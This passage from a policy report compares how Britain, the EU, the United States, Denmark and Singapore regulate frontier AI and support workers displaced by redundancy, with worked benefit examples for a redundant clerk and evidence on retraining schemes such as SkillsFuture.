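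The EU also gives industry more public support than its reputation as a regulator suggests. In 2025 the Commission set out to raise €200 billion for AI investment, including €20 billion for very large computing sites called gigafactories. Much of that is private money the Commission hopes to attract, as with Britain's growth zones. The EU has no close equivalent of the AIEI, but Eurostat surveys firms' use of AI every year. In 2025 it found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI, close to the British rate of about one in five. The surveys differ, and most of the Act's duties on employers had not begun, but the figures give little support to the idea that regulation explains slow adoption in Britain or Europe.

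### European money for displaced workers

The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund helps governments pay for training, job search and business start-ups after large redundancies. Since 2021 it has covered restructuring for any reason, including automation, so workers don't have to prove that they lost their jobs because of trade or AI. A government can normally apply when at least 200 people in a company, or in one industry and region, lose work within a few months. The fund does not replace ordinary unemployment benefits.

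The 500 call-centre redundancies at British Gas would have been enough to qualify if Britain were still a member, but the loss of one clerk at a wholesaler or 20 posts at the insurer would not. The fund is also small, with an annual limit of about €35 million, enough to help 10,000 people across 27 countries at €3,500 each. The European Social Fund Plus, worth close to €100 billion over seven years, also pays for training, but most of it goes to other purposes, such as reducing poverty. Displaced workers in the EU therefore depend mainly on support from their own countries.

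### Denmark's insurance and training

Denmark makes it fairly easy to dismiss workers but supports them generously afterwards. Most workers pay around £60 a month to belong to a state-subsidised unemployment insurance fund. After a year's membership, a worker who has earned enough and loses her job can receive up to 90% of her former pay, net of an 8% payroll contribution, for up to two years. In 2025 the benefit was capped at roughly DKK 21,000 (about £2,400) a month, with a higher cap for some people in the first three months.

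The table applies each system to a clerk who earns £500 a week and has worked for ten years at a small firm. The American column uses a typical state.

| | Britain | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 10 weeks | None | 6 months |
| Statutory redundancy pay | £6,000 | None | None |
| Monthly benefit at first | £414 | About £1,080 | About £1,800, before tax |
| Share of gross pay | 19% | 50% | 83% |
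| How long it lasts | 6 months | Up to 6 months | Up to 2 years |
| Total in the first six months without work, including redundancy pay | £8,500 | £6,500 | £10,800 |

The British clerk does better than her American counterpart because of her redundancy pay. A colleague with only 18 months at the firm but enough earlier National Insurance contributions would get about £2,500 in six months, while an American on the same wage could get £6,500. In the second year, only the Dane would have most of her former income. Her benefit is capped, so it would replace a smaller share of a higher salary, about 58% at £50,000.

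Denmark also pays people while they learn. Workers can take short public vocational courses and receive an allowance of up to the maximum unemployment benefit, and some collective agreements pay for two weeks a year of courses that workers choose. A clerk who expected her job to disappear could start retraining before she lost it without giving up her income, unlike in Britain.

### Which system does Britain resemble?

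British ministers want some distance from Washington. At the July hearing, the Business and Trade Committee discussed a Financial Times report that the incoming Prime Minister's team was worried about a US-centred model of "unfettered tech boosterism". Narayan said America was extremely focused on the frontier and somewhat less on adoption, the reverse of Britain's priorities.

On frontier AI, though, Britain's approach is close to the US federal government's. AISI and CAISI both test models by agreement with developers, and neither country has a national law that compels access. Britain differs much more from the United States as a whole, because California already requires the largest developers to disclose their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the White House has shown that it can force a model off the market. Britain has neither these requirements nor this power, and after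 more than two years of promising a frontier law, it has fewer binding rules for these companies than California does.

Britain's welfare state is closer to Europe's than to America's in some respects. A redundant clerk keeps access to the NHS, gets redundancy pay and can claim Universal Credit for as long as she is poor enough to qualify. But European systems differ widely, and Britain replaces a smaller share of a middle earner's lost wages than Denmark and many American states do. Its law on unfair dismissal is much closer to Europe's, since most American employers can dismiss workers without giving a good reason.

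Both British institutes have counterparts abroad. AISI came first and CAISI followed its example, while the EU's AI Office has testing powers that AISI lacks. The AIEI is similar to the American hub, and both rely on LinkedIn, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft for data or cooperation. Britain is more unusual in placing AISI's early evidence about AI's abilities in the same department as economic research, though the advantage is still theoretical because the AIEI has not yet published anything.

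### What is worth copying?

The United States has light federal rules and the world's most successful AI industry, which is the best argument for copying its approach. But copying the rules would not give Britain that industry, because American companies also have a vast home market and far more capital, and no frontier law has been holding British companies back. The summer's export controls also suggest that a country without clear legislation may get sudden orders that companies cannot plan for, rather than light regulation.

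The state laws are a better model. OpenAI and Anthropic already write safety frameworks for California and must have a system for reporting incidents there. A British law could require them to send AISI the same documents and reports, at little extra cost. Reynolds would find it hard to argue that a company would abandon British customers over a duty it already performs at home. The main objection is that these laws rely on developers' own accounts of their safety, so Britain would also need to give AISI a right to test models or require an audit like the one in Illinois.

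The strongest attraction of the EU's approach is that the Commission could restrict a dangerous model's sale in the EU if its developer refused to cooperate, whereas AISI can only try to persuade the company. But Britain lacks the bargaining power that a market of 450 million people gives the EU. The delay to the hiring rules is another reason for caution, because employers spent money preparing for August 2026 and then learned that the date had been postponed by 16 months. Britain could adopt the simplest requirement, a duty to tell workers before employers use software to assess them, without waiting for European technical standards or copying the whole Act.

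Denmark's system has the advantage of protecting workers whatever caused their redundancy, so the state does not need to detect an AI shock or set a trigger before it pays. Denmark also had the highest AI adoption in the EU in 2025, at 42% of firms, more than double the average, though generous benefits are only one possible reason. Judging by Humlum and Vestergaard's results, the system has not yet had to cope with large job losses from AI.

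The main argument against copying Denmark's system is its cost. If AI made 100,000 British workers redundant in a year and each received £1,800 a month, supporting them for six months would cost about £1.1 billion, and for two years £4.3 billion. The total would be higher because the insurance would also cover people who lost work for other reasons. In the late 2010s Denmark also spent nearly 2% of its national income on training, subsidised jobs and help with finding work. For Britain, each 1% would be about £30 billion a year. Danes accept high taxes to pay for this, and their unions and employers have run parts of the system for decades.

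Britain could start by adopting Denmark's allowance for people who train while still employed. A ten-week course costing £2,000, plus 80% of a clerk's wage during it, would come to £6,000 per person. At that rate, £60 million, the amount the October Budget gave the Sovereign AI Fund, would pay for 10,000 people a year.

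## Singapore

Singapore also pays people while they retrain, although its taxes are far lower than Denmark's and it has no full unemployment insurance. It is at least as keen as Britain to gain from AI, and it has spent more than a decade building a national adult training system. Its results give some idea of what a state can do for mid-career workers without a welfare budget as large as Denmark's.

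### An AI strategy with training attached

Singapore published national AI strategies in 2019 and 2023. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* sets ten new priorities for 2026. One is to launch "national AI Missions", government-led projects in chosen industries, while encouraging ordinary firms to adopt AI.

Lawrence Wong, the prime minister and finance minister, announced the missions in his Budget on 12 February 2026. They cover four sectors, including advanced manufacturing, and Wong chairs a new National AI Council that oversees them (HRM Asia, *Singapore Budget 2026*, 2026). Firms get grants and larger tax incentives for adopting AI (Singapore Budget, *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage*, 2026).

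The same Budget reorganised support for workers. The government has since merged the agency that funded courses with the one that helped people find jobs, forming the Skills and Workforce Development Agency. In September the new agency opened a career hub. *New skills agency opens one-stop career hub* (Oh, 2026) reports that citizens aged 18 or over who attend a course from the agency's selected list get six months' free use of a premium AI tool such as ChatGPT Plus. Like AI Skills Boost, the offer mostly helps adoption, and the AI companies may gain paying customers when the six months end.

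On safety, Singapore relies largely on voluntary measures. It has no general AI law and no counterpart to California's rules for frontier developers. It has published governance frameworks since 2019, including one for AI agents in January 2026. Companies can use AI Verify, a free toolkit, to test their own systems against the government's principles. Singapore's safety institute, like AISI, cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. Binding rules deal with narrower problems, such as deepfakes of election candidates. Wong promised in his Budget to "review regulations and create sandboxes", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore to Form National AI Council Chaired by PM Wong* (2026). A sandbox lets a firm try out a product under a regulator's supervision.

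This approach suits a country of about six million people whose firms mainly use foreign models, because Singapore has little power to impose rules on OpenAI. Its framework for AI agents offers the kind of practical guidance that British businesses requested after the October Budget. But its example is of little use to Britain in drafting legislation on frontier AI.

### How SkillsFuture works

SkillsFuture, the national training system, began in 2015. Its help increases at 40, and a separate payment supports people who lose their jobs.

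| Support | Who can get it | Amount | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic credit | Citizens from age 25 | S$500 for course fees | More than half of eligible people aged 30 to 75 have used some credit since 2015 |
| Mid-career credit | Citizens aged 40 and over | A further S$4,000 for selected courses | 36,000 users in the first year, to April 2025 |
| Full-time training allowance | Citizens aged 40 and over on approved long courses | Half of previous pay, from S$300 to S$3,000 a month | 5,300 recipients in 2025 |
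| Part-time training allowance | The same age group, from March 2026 | S$300 a month | Expected to reach 10,000 people a year |
| Jobseeker Support | Residents aged 21 and over who lost a job involuntarily and earned S$5,000 a month or less | Up to S$6,000 over six months | 5,700 people by the end of July 2026 |

The mid-career credit is worth about £2,350 at S$1.70 to the pound. It comes on top of course subsidies of up to 70% of fees for citizens generally and up to 90% for those aged 40 and over. The Ministry of Education's *Career Impact of SkillsFuture Credits, Mid-Career Training Allowance and Level-Up Programme* (2025) justifies the age limit on the grounds that older workers' qualifications are more likely to be out of date and their family responsibilities make it harder to stop earning.

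The training allowance addresses that second problem. A person can receive it for up to 24 months in a lifetime while studying for a full qualification or taking a course designed for career changers. About 700 full-time programmes qualified in 2025. In October 2026 the government extended mid-career support to 140 more programmes, including some in technology and finance, according to CNA's *SkillsFuture mid-career support to cover 140 more training programmes* (2026). Officials capped the allowance at half of previous pay to preserve the incentive to return to work, according to SkillsFuture Singapore's *Frequently Asked Questions for SkillsFuture Level-Up Programme (SFLP)* (2024).

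Jobseeker Support began in April 2025, and permanent residents joined citizens in the scheme in 2026. According to the Singapore government's *Factsheet on SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme*, claimants must also live in a home with an annual value (its estimated yearly rent) of no more than S$31,000 and have worked for at least six of the previous twelve months. Each month they earn points for activities such as attending career fairs or meeting a career coach, and they are paid only if they reach a target. Tan See Leng, then the manpower minister, told Parliament that the scheme was a way to encourage people to look for work, not "unemployment insurance" (Seow, 2024, *Jobseekers support not 'insurance' but 'nudge' for 'positive job-seeking behaviour'*).

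### What the clerk would receive

Suppose the redundant accounts clerk is a 45-year-old Singaporean who earned S$3,700 a month, about the same as her British counterpart. She immediately starts a six-month, full-time course that qualifies for the allowance. If the course costs S$10,000 and she gets the 90% subsidy, her credit easily covers the remaining S$1,000.

The table compares her allowance with the most she could get from Jobseeker Support if she looked for work instead. The monthly limits for Jobseeker Support come from the training company OOM.

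| Month | Training allowance | Jobseeker Support, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S$1,850 | S$1,500 |
| 2 | S$1,850 | S$1,250 |
| 3 | S$1,850 | S$1,000 |
| 4 | S$1,850 | S$750 |
| 5 | S$1,850 | S$750 |
| 6 | S$1,850 | S$750 |
| **Total** | **S$11,100** | **S$6,000** |

According to the factsheet, eligible training counts as a job-search activity, so she might be able to claim both, but it is unclear whether she could receive both in full at the same time. Counting only the training allowance, she would receive about £6,500 over the six months. The British clerk would receive £2,500 in benefits, or £8,500 including statutory redundancy pay.

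Singapore does not require employers to give redundancy pay. Many customarily pay between two weeks' and one month's salary for each year of service, which would give the clerk at least S$17,000 after ten years. But she would be entitled to it only if it were in her contract. The government is now considering compulsory payments, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *刘洁敏：劳动力市场可能进一步恶化 政府未雨绸缪加强保障* (2026).

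### Does the retraining work?

The best evidence comes from the Career Conversion Programme, in which, unlike the clerk's course, an employer hires a jobseeker before training her. The state pays up to 70% of her salary during the training, or up to 90% if she is 40 or over or long-term unemployed.

*Impact Evaluation of Workforce Singapore's Place-and-Train Career Conversion Programme* (Zhang and Ng, 2024) covers more than 17,900 people who joined the programme between 2017 and 2022. Zhang and Ng matched them with non-participants of similar age, sex, industry, firm size, pay and work history. They checked that the two groups' wages had followed the same trend before participants joined, then compared how much wages changed afterwards.

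Participants earned 2.5% more than the comparison group in the year they joined, and about 6% more in each of the next four years. Over those four years, the gain was 8.8% for participants aged 40 and over and 5.7% for younger ones. For the clerk, a gain of 8.8% would be about S$325 a month. Two years after joining, 90.3% of participants were in work, compared with 86.6% of the comparison group.

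The results are encouraging, particularly because the wage gains outlasted the salary subsidy. But matching cannot account for everything an employer notices at an interview, such as motivation. Zhang and Ng, who worked at the manpower ministry, also excluded participants who had spent less than three months at the company that hired them, so some placements that failed early are missing from the data. For the employment result, they compared participants with other people who had just started new jobs. The study therefore shows that participants were more likely to stay in work, but not how many unemployed people would have found a job without the programme.

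Evidence is much weaker for courses people take before they have a job. Of 15,000 people who completed a SkillsFuture Career Transition Programme between June 2022 and June 2025, 51% found new roles within six months, according to SkillsFuture Singapore's *More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture Credit* (2026). The figure was 44% for courses in information and communications technology, and the Ministry of Education (2026) said it had not tracked those learners' wages. Neither figure has a comparison group or includes people who dropped out.

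*MOM plans to increase worker support ahead of job market shifts* (Ng, 2026) reports that 54.9% of all redundant workers now find a job within six months. This figure cannot be fairly compared with the courses' placement rates, because people changing career face a harder search and their six months begin only when the course ends. Still, the placement rates provide no evidence that the courses get people back to work sooner. The Institute for Adult Learning (2025) found that structured training alone did not significantly raise wages in Singapore, and that formal education and job design mattered more.

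The evidence for Jobseeker Support has a similar gap. Two-thirds of recipients found work within six months of joining, but the manpower ministry says it is too early to judge the scheme and is comparing recipients with similar jobseekers who got no help, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *求职援助计划惠及5700人 逾六成半年内找到新工作* (2026).

### Who does not take part

Very few people use the most generous parts of the system. By early 2025, about 28,000 of the 2.1 million people eligible for the mid-career credit (1.3%) had used it, according to People Matters. The 36,000 who used it in its first full year claimed S$24 million, or less than S$700 each out of a possible S$4,000. In 2025, 5,300 people received the training allowance, about one in 400 of those eligible for the credit. Short courses attract far more people, and the number of learners rose to 606,000 in 2025, partly because an older credit was about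 to expire.

Jobseeker Support has also reached fewer people than ministers expected. The Ministry of Manpower's *SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support* estimated that 60,000 residents a year would be eligible, equivalent to 45,000 in the nine months from April to December 2025. In that time just over 4,000 joined, from more than 10,000 applications (Batam News Asia, *Jobseeker support in Singapore*, 2026). Some of those who never applied probably found work quickly. Many of the applicants rejected early on had not lost their jobs involuntarily (The Star, *Over 7,200 Singaporeans apply for Jobseeker Support scheme*, 2025).

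The income limit excludes many of the office workers whom AI may affect. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Retrenched resident PMETs aged 45 to 59* (2026) shows that only about 20% of redundant professionals, managers and technicians in that age group were eligible in 2023 and 2024. Fewer than half of those who lost their jobs in 2025 were back in work within six months. Self-employed people and gig workers cannot claim. Most citizens in their thirties get no training allowance, although the government planned to offer one to lower-paid workers in that age group from early 2026. Migrants make up more than a third of the workforce. Those with permanent residence can claim Jobseeker Support but not the training allowance, and the rest can claim neither.

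These gaps matter more now that work is harder to find. Ten years ago, 64.6% of redundant workers found a job within six months, almost ten percentage points more than now. In October, CNA's *Fresh grads taking longer to secure jobs* (2026) reported that clerical, sales and service workers were among the groups with the sharpest decline. Redundancies reached about 4,800 in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since the pandemic. Jasmin Lau, the acting manpower minister, mainly blamed tariffs and conflict in the Middle East. She told Ng that AI was not yet displacing workers, but that some firms were hiring more slowly while they tried it out.

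Andrew Western gave British MPs a similar assessment of displacement that month, but Lau drew a different conclusion. She called her plans "anticipatory" and said the ministry was considering more generous help for middle-income professionals and removing age limits from some schemes. It may also extend Jobseeker Support to more people and for longer, according to CNA's *More support for retrenched workers, longer training stints for fresh grads* (2026), though Lau gave no amounts or dates.

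### What would work in Britain?

Some of Singapore's advantages would be hard to reproduce in Britain. Almost every job there is within commuting distance of every college, whereas a clerk in Blyth might retrain for work that exists only in Leeds. Resident unemployment was 2.8% in 2025, so employers had more reason to risk hiring a career changer than employers in Britain, where the rate is 4.6%.

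Singapore also has unusual power over employers because so many need permits for foreign staff. Lau is considering restricting access to foreign workers for firms that could afford redundancy pay but withhold it. The same measure would not put pressure on a British wholesaler that hires only local people.

Singapore's tax and benefit systems also differ from Britain's. Singaporean employees pay up to a fifth of their wages into personal accounts for retirement, housing and healthcare, and the state provides less general income support, so a training allowance fills a larger gap there. In Britain, its value would depend on how it interacted with Universal Credit. An allowance of half the clerk's pay would be £1,083 a month. If she rented her home and already qualified for £1,025 a month in Universal Credit, and ministers deducted the allowance in full from that, she would gain only £58 a month.

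Hiring people before training them depends least on these conditions. An employer in Leeds can hire and train a former clerk just as one in Singapore can, and Britain already subsidises jobs for young people through the Jobs Guarantee. Opening a similar scheme to people over 40 would target the group that gained most in Zhang and Ng's study. The scheme would be expensive, since 90% of the clerk's salary for six months is £11,700, and some employers would claim the subsidy for people they would have hired anyway. A small trial could measure how often that happens before ministers paid for a national scheme.

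Britain could also link a training allowance to previous pay, because employers already report wages to HMRC whenever they pay staff. If the same share of people used it as in Singapore, about 100,000 would claim each year. Paying each half of the clerk's wage for six months would cost roughly £650 million a year before savings on other benefits. The results of Singapore's courses don't yet justify spending that much, so a British allowance should probably begin with courses linked to a job.

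Britain could adopt two other features at little cost. It could count approved full-time training as job search, so that the clerk could keep her jobseeker's allowance while she studied. It could also publish how many people find work after each type of course. Singapore's agency uses these placement rates when it decides whether to keep funding a programme, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Effectiveness of SkillsFuture programmes* (2026). A redundant clerk would learn more about a course from these rates, even without a comparison group, than from the number of people who have completed it.
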